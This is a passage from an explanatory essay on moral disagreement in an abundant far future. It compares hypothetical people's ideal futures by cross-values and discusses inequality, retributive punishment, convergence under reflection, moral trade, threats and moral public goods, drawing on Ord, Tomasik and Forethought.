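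Others object to inequality itself, however it arises. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which some people live short, natural lives and others live extraordinarily long, enhanced ones. Suppose half the population has lifetime welfare of 100 and the other half has 10,000. Ada takes the average welfare, 5,050, and subtracts the average gap between two people picked at random, 4,950. She scores this future at 100, the same as one in which everyone has 100. If she gave the gap a tenth more weight, the score would be −395, and she would consider this future worse than an empty universe, even though everyone in it had a good life.

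Parfit called the main problem with such views the *levelling down objection*. By Ada's standard, taking the enhancements away from half the population could improve the future, although it would help nobody. Many egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value, so a more equal world can be better in one way and worse overall. Other egalitarians mainly object to poverty, or to some people having power over others. Abundance could end poverty and still leave a few people in control of everyone else.

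### Punishment

A *retributivist* thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their punishment benefits nobody. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant imagined the people of an island deciding to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He held that they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, although no society would remain for the execution to protect.

Conrad agrees with Kant that wrongdoers deserve to be punished. Vera, who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness, thinks punishment is justified only when it prevents something worse. Today both would send a murderer to prison, Conrad because the murderer deserves it and Vera because he might kill again. If a future civilisation could reform murderers painlessly, Vera would see no further reason to punish them, but Conrad still would. Their disagreement would matter even more if that civilisation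 could also keep an offender alive and in pain for a million years.

This disagreement can matter even when it involves very few resources. Suppose Conrad's ideal future is the same as Maria's except for one prison, where the worst offenders suffer for as long as the stars last. Elsa would score that future at almost exactly 1, because the prison is such a small part of it. Nils would consider it worse than an empty universe. Conrad considers the punishment just, and might think that releasing the prisoners would spoil an otherwise excellent future.

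Retributivists disagree about how much punishment people deserve. Many want it to be proportionate, which would rule out endless pain for a finite crime. Religious believers also disagree about who should inflict it. In the Supplement to the *Summa Theologiae*, which followers of Thomas Aquinas compiled from his earlier work, the saints rejoice when they see the damned suffer, though only because of God's justice and their own escape. But in his letter to the Romans, Paul tells Christians to leave vengeance to God. A Christian could therefore believe in hell and still think it monstrous for humans to build one.

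Part of the disagreement may be factual. Some retributivists would change their minds if they became convinced that offenders could not have acted otherwise. Others think such offenders could still deserve punishment.

According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a LessWrong essay, deliberate harm will plausibly become the main source of future harm. Progress has greatly reduced deaths from infection and hunger, so the harm that remains in a very advanced civilisation may increasingly depend on what powerful people want. The essay lists fanatical ideology among the main causes of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800, and notes that fanatics typically believe their enemies deserve extreme punishment. One reader objected that the Mongols needed little ideology to conquer and kill, and that large imbalances of power are the real danger. The two explanations are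 compatible, since overwhelming power would let a fanatic carry out whatever punishment they thought just.

The essay also estimates, with high uncertainty, that between 500 million and 1 billion people are ideological fanatics. Part of the evidence is a 2013 survey suggesting that about 350 million Muslims supported the death penalty for leaving Islam. These figures are weak evidence about the far future, because someone who supports an execution needn't support endless torture.

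Bargaining might not solve the problem. Nils would give up almost anything to close Conrad's prison, but Conrad might think it wrong to trade justice for anything. Nils's concern would also expose him to blackmail by people with no interest in justice.

### Which disputes abundance would settle

Some present disputes are mostly about scarce resources, while others only seem to be. The table divides each of four familiar disputes into parts that abundance would affect differently.

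| Dispute | Effect of abundance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes for schools and hospitals | Mostly dissolves it | Good services would require little sacrifice |
| Taxes to reduce inequality | Could enlarge it | Some people could own galaxies or live far longer than others |
| Borders and jobs | Mostly dissolves it | Few people would depend on a wage |
| Borders and culture | Shrinks it, except over unique places | Groups could live apart, but only one of them can govern Jerusalem |
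| Abortion as a practice | Shrinks it | Unwanted pregnancies could become very rare |
| The moral status of the unborn | Could enlarge it | People might create and discard huge numbers of unfinished minds |
| Sexual ethics | Preserves it | Most objections have little to do with scarcity |

Better contraception could make abortion rare without settling whether a fetus has a right to life, and artificial wombs might let a woman end a pregnancy without ending the life of the fetus. Neither would satisfy everyone. Nearly half of the adults Pew Research Center surveyed in India and Nigeria thought contraception was wrong. The underlying question would return in a new form if engineers often deleted partly built digital minds before they became conscious, which could happen trillions of times a day. Someone who objects to abortion because a fetus would otherwise become a person might object to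 this too.

Wealth does little to resolve disputes over sexual ethics. A husband can feel just as betrayed by an affair however rich the couple is. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that technological progress could continue to undermine traditional ways of living, so a rich future might look worse on conservative and religious views. People may change their minds for other reasons. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who thought divorce was wrong fell from 59% to 30%, but in India it rose from 53% to 65%.

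If humans settled enough planets, people who disagree about sex, religion or family life could live apart. This would satisfy those who care mainly about how their own community lives, but not someone who thinks abortion kills a person, because they would object to it just as much on a planet they never visited.

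## Which disagreements separate people most

Living on separate planets would settle some disagreements but not others. To see which disagreements would deprive people of the most value, we can compare several ideal futures at once by their cross-values. A cross-value is the share of one person's achievable value that another person's ideal future provides.

### Five ideal futures compared

The comparison uses five people and makes these assumptions:

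- All the reachable stars are available, and no aliens want them. An empty universe scores 0.
- Elsa is a hedonist who accepts the total view and weighs happiness and suffering equally. She fills every star system with bliss minds.
- Leon also accepts the total view, but he multiplies pleasure by goods such as friendship and knowledge, so bliss alone is worth nothing to him. His citizens are free humans who get a tenth as much pleasure from each unit of energy as bliss minds do.
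- Vera is like Elsa, except that she gives suffering a hundred times as much weight.
- Rosa counts only humans and wants them to live as they choose. Her score for *x* star systems of such people is *x* ÷ (*x* + 0.25), but here it stops rising at ten. She leaves the other stars alone.
- Tom wants every star beyond the sun left wild. He leaves the solar system to a common-sense utopia.
- In Elsa's, Leon's and Vera's futures, 2% of experience is suffering unless someone takes precautions. Each 1% of resources spent on precautions divides the suffering by ten. Elsa and Leon spend 1%, and Vera spends 3%. Rosa subtracts bads from goods before applying her ceiling, so this little suffering hardly affects her scores.

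Each row gives one person's scores for all five futures. The numbers are illustrations, rounded to two decimal places.

| Scored by | Elsa's future | Leon's future | Vera's future | Rosa's future | Tom's future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Leon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vera | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosa | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the twenty scores people give each other's futures round to 0. Elsa and Leon both want as much total value as possible, yet he gets nothing from her future. Rosa and Tom have no ends in common, but each would be happy with the other's future because they want different stars.

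Many of these scores depend on a single assumption:

| New assumption | What changes |
|---|---|
| Each tenfold cut in suffering takes 30% of resources | Elsa's future falls from 0.82 to −1.8 for Vera, and Vera's falls from 0.98 to 0.73 for Elsa |
| A full life uses only a tenth more energy than a bliss mind | Leon's future rises from 0.10 to 0.91 for Elsa |
| Wild planets hold animals that have a hundredth as much experience as bliss minds would, 60% of it suffering | Tom's and Rosa's futures fall from 0 to −0.62 for Vera |
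| Leon adds goods together instead of multiplying them | He builds bliss minds and agrees with Elsa, but his future falls from 1 to 0 for Rosa |
| Leon's citizens are digital minds, which Rosa doesn't count as human | Leon's future falls from 1 to 0 for Rosa |
| Rosa lets Elsa use her spare stars | Rosa's future rises from 0 to almost 1 for Elsa and falls from almost 1 to 0 for Tom |

### Ranking the axes

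A disagreement can separate people in several ways, so the next table ranks seven axes by four tests, with 1st for the axis that separates people most. Each axis has a pair of people from the earlier examples. The tests are:

- **Loss:** the average share of their ideal that the two people lose in each other's futures, counting anything worse than nothing as a total loss.
- **Abhorrence:** the lower of their two cross-values, where 0 is waste and anything below it is abhorrence.
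- **Evenness:** the size of the smaller side in surveys.
- **Division:** the largest share of their ideals that both people can get at once by dividing the galaxies between their two plans.

The suffering row assumes that precautions are expensive.

| Axis | Loss | Abhorrence | Evenness | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild nature (Maria and Tom) | 1st (100%) | 4th= (0) | No survey | 2nd (50%) |
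| What makes a life good (Elsa and Leon) | 2nd (95%) | 4th= (0) | 4th= (13%) | 3rd (53%) |
| Number of lives (Maria and Ines) | 3rd (90%) | 1st (−40) | 4th= (15%) | 1st (21%) |
| Suffering (Elsa and Vera) | 4th (64%) | 2nd (−1.8) | 2nd= (37%) | 4th (75%) |
| Worship (Maria and Daniel) | 5th (55%) | 4th= (0) | 1st (no majority) | 5th (91%) |
| Which beings count (Nadia and Karl) | 6th (53%) | 3rd (−0.8) | 2nd= (38%) | 6th (95%) |
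| Scale (Maria and Omar) | 7th (50%) | 4th= (0) | 6th (probably few) | 7th (almost 100%) |

The evenness figures are rough because no survey respondents were asked about galaxies. No religion has more than 29% of the world's people. In the United States, 38% would support legal rights for sentient AI. In one experiment, 37% of participants weighed happiness and unhappiness equally, and in another survey 15% thought that a possible child's suffering mattered but its happiness did not. Among philosophers, 13% favour hedonism. The median ideal size people gave for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, which suggests that few people want a happy population to grow without limit.

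Ranking the disagreements by loss or by division gives almost the same order, because someone who gets nothing from the other side's galaxies must rely on their own. The disagreement about the number of lives moves from third to first because Ines considers Maria's galaxies worse than empty ones. Even if Ines controlled 98% of the galaxies, Maria's 2% would cancel most of what Ines gained.

The disagreement over wild nature ranks first for loss but only joint fourth for abhorrence. Maria and Tom each consider the other's galaxies a waste, but neither would give up anything to have them destroyed. The disagreement over which beings count ranks higher for abhorrence than for loss, because Karl abhors Nadia's city but she would lose very little in his.

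Ranking disagreements by how evenly people split gives the order that differs most from the others, because it measures how many people are on each side, not how much each would lose. People already live with religious differences, so they know which side they are on, but hardly anyone has had to decide how many minds a star should support.

The disagreement about scale involves the most extreme numbers. It still ranks last on every test that gives a numerical result, because only Maria loses and Omar has no use for the galaxies she wants.

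The order also depends on the choice of pairs. If Ines's critical level were 0.5 instead of 3, she and Maria would lose only 13% on average, and neither would abhor the other's plan. If precautions took few resources, the average loss for Elsa and Vera would fall from 64% to 10%. Punishment is harder to rank, since Nils thinks no amount of happiness could make up for Conrad's prison. It would probably be near the top for abhorrence and near the bottom for resources involved.

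### How disagreements combine

Vera disagrees with Leon about both suffering and what makes a life good. If they disagreed only about suffering, she would get 0.82 of her ideal, and if they disagreed only about what makes a life good, she would get 0.10. With both disagreements, she gets 0.82 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, which multiplies independent factors, works the same way. We can treat each factor as the share of a person's ideal that remains after one disagreement. Each factor averages one half, so the product of five factors averages (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future that scores just 0.034 is in the top quarter, and about one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

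| Number of disagreements | Average share left if each leaves between 0 and 1 | Share left if each leaves 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Five mild disagreements can therefore do less damage than one that halves the value of the future.

The model doesn't work for abhorrence, because multiplying −1.8 by −0.8 gives 1.4, which would make a future that is terrible in two ways better than ideal. It also assumes that a failure on one axis spoils everything else. If value were the average of the five factors instead of their product, the expected score would stay at 0.5 regardless of the number of factors.

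### Whether reflection would bring people together

On a hopeful view, most of these disagreements are really about facts, so a wiser civilisation would settle them. Vera may give suffering extra weight only because the worst human pains are stronger than the best human pleasures. If so, she would stop giving it extra weight once she could compare feelings directly. Joan is neutral about creating happy people because she distinguishes improving someone's life from creating someone new. She might give up that distinction if she learned that nothing deep makes her the same person from one year to the next.

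Other disagreements may come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit as soon as someone pointed them out. Forethought expects advanced AI to help with both kinds of error, and imagines people running billions of simulations of how their own views would develop.

But learning facts can also widen disagreements. If Elsa and Vera discovered that precautions against suffering took 30% of resources, Vera would come to find Elsa's future abhorrent, although neither had changed her values.

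Forethought's main argument against convergence is that ethics has many free parameters, questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. One is which kind of hedonium to make, which could divide even classical utilitarians. Others are which goods matter, how to trade them off, and exactly how quickly extra amounts lose value. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much to trust first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far to follow an argument away from one's starting views. Even if two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of twenty such questions, they would have only a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

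If there are moral facts, people could converge on them. But the correct view might seem so alien that people who came to believe it wouldn't act on it. If believing it would motivate them, they might prefer not to learn it, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity.

Past moral progress is weak evidence that people's values will converge. Forethought points out that victims of discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting and organising, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform, and neither condition is certain to last.

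The argument from free parameters makes complete agreement very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the remaining disagreements would be serious. If Maria and Ines ended up with critical levels 0.1 apart, each would get 99.5% of her ideal from the other's plan. The argument is much stronger if the best experience is far better than the next best.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) also expects disagreements about values to outlast those about facts. Someone else's belief is evidence about the world, so rational people should move towards each other's beliefs, but someone else's desire doesn't give you the same kind of reason to share it.

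### Moral trade

People who never agree might still be able to bargain. Ord (2015) uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that are possible because people's moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about poverty. She gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better for it. In another, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to donate $1,000, she to a campaign for gun rights and he to one for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead.

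Tomasik applies the idea to the far future. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wild habitats. If each side has a 50% chance of taking control and scores victory at 100 and defeat at 0, each has an expected score of 50 from a fight. If they instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists care about least, and keep some of every species, each side might score the result at 60.

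The five people from the first table could also compromise. The next table compares a contest, which each has a one in five chance of winning, to an equal division of the galaxies. In the last column, Rosa keeps ten stars from her fifth and gives Elsa the rest.

| | Contest for everything | Equal fifths | Rosa trades with Elsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Leon | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
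| Vera | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Rosa | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Division helps Rosa because her value is bounded, so a small certain share is worth far more to her than a small chance of everything. People with linear value, like Leon, gain nothing from certainty alone, because a fifth of the galaxies is worth exactly as much to them as a one in five chance of them all. But Elsa gains a great deal from Rosa's spare stars and could offer something Rosa wants more in return, such as protection for Rosa's ten. Forethought describes a similar bargain in which people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take every other galaxy, which gives both groups nearly everything they want.

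Tom loses half of what he had because Rosa would otherwise have left her spare stars wild. Ord warns that trades can make things worse by the standards of people outside them, just as a factory's smoke can harm people who don't buy its products. Tom could try to make Rosa a better offer than Elsa's, but it would have to come out of his own share.

Two people with linear value can sometimes both do better by sharing one plan for all the galaxies than by dividing them. Suppose precautions take a lot of resources, and Elsa and Vera each run half the galaxies in their own way. Elsa scores the result at 0.86 and Vera at −0.41. If they instead used 15% of resources everywhere on precautions, suffering would fall to about a third of its original level, and Elsa would score the result at 0.87 and Vera at 0.55. Maria and Ines could also gain from a shared plan. If every life had welfare of about 3.2,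 each would get about 36% of her ideal, compared with 21% from the best division.

Large gains of this kind depend on finding a plan that suits both sides. In the model, no plan suits both Leon and Tom, because every star one of them uses is useless to the other.

### Trust, abhorrence and threats

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up without the deal. Even Paul may not know what he would have done. The prospect of payment can also encourage bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop.

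Distance would make trust even harder. Tomasik considers a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across. Delegates sent as radio signals from its edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to return. Nobody could easily check whether the inhabitants of a distant galaxy had kept their promises. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the cosmos before anyone sends out the first probes, although the values of later generations might still change.

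Some people wouldn't want to compromise. If the value someone places on resources grows with the square of the amount they control, half the galaxies are worth only a quarter as much to them as all the galaxies, so they would rather toss a coin for everything. Others hold sacred values, and offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. Tomasik notes that they may still accept a concession on something else they hold sacred.

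When one side abhors suffering that the other causes, the two can bargain most easily if the suffering is a side effect. Elsa doesn't want the 2% of suffering that Vera hates for its own sake, so she will accept a different method if offered enough in return. Conrad wants his prisoners to suffer, so he might refuse any offer.

People who care about suffering are also exposed to threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources he could have used for good. If people used just under 1% of resources to carry out such threats, the suffering would cancel out all the bliss from the rest in Vera's view, while in Elsa's view only about 2% of the value would be lost.

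Forethought considers, for different standards of value, how likely trade is to produce a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. This likelihood depends heavily on whether anyone carries out threats.

| Kind of value | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, with goods and bads counted jointly and similar weights | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, with bads weighing heavily or counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
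| Linear, with similar weights | Uncertain | Unlikely without unusually compatible values |
| Linear, with bads weighing heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely without unusually compatible values |

These are rough judgments. According to the essay, there is little public research on threats, partly because publicising the subject could encourage them. A legal system that banned threats might help, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept it or that it would last.

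### Goods that many people value a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) describes how people with linear value could gain far more from cooperation. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each person may care too little to pay for it alone, but they might all be better off if everyone contributed.

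Suppose a million people like Felix each own a galaxy. Each values copies of himself a thousand times as much as the same number of happy strangers, and doesn't value copies of the others at all. If they all act alone, each fills his own galaxy with copies of himself and scores 1. If they all agree to create happy strangers instead, each gets a million galaxies of strangers, which he values a thousandth as much, so he scores 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. By comparison, two people with linear value and equal shares can at most double their scores by finding a use of resources that suits them both.

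Such a deal is worthwhile only if more than a thousand people join. Felix and his brother Hugo would gain nothing from making it alone, because two galaxies of happy strangers would be worth only 0.002 to each of them. With enough people, even very selfish ones could choose to spend nearly everything on strangers. Forethought concludes that distributing power widely could help, as long as people can coordinate.

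Coordination is difficult because each person does best if only the others contribute. Felix would like the other 999,999 people to create strangers while he keeps making copies of himself. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this temptation, but one refusal blocks it. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each may hope that enough others will. Someone might even change his values before the negotiations so that he no longer cares about strangers and nobody asks him to contribute. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

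It also considers cooperation without a contract. If the universe contains huge numbers of people who make decisions in much the same way as Felix, then his choice to create happy strangers is evidence that many of them probably do so too. This would give him a reason to contribute even if he ruled alone, but only if he thinks he should act on what his choices reveal about people he can't affect. Decision theorists disagree about whether he should.

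The argument also depends on how people weigh shared goods against private wants. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods, making those goods cheaper won't change how much they spend. If people's private wants are limited, dividing wealth among many people who can't coordinate may reduce spending on shared goods, since each person satisfies those wants first. Cooperation also can't start from something people don't value at all, so it wouldn't persuade Leon to pay for bliss minds or Tom to pay for cities.

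People might also coordinate with only some others. A nationalist who values benefits to their nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone will do better by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. People might also coordinate to produce something others abhor. For example, if enough people each cared slightly about punishing wrongdoers, together they could fund Conrad's prison. Forethought doubts that such cases would be the norm, because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but acknowledges that people who focus on preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.
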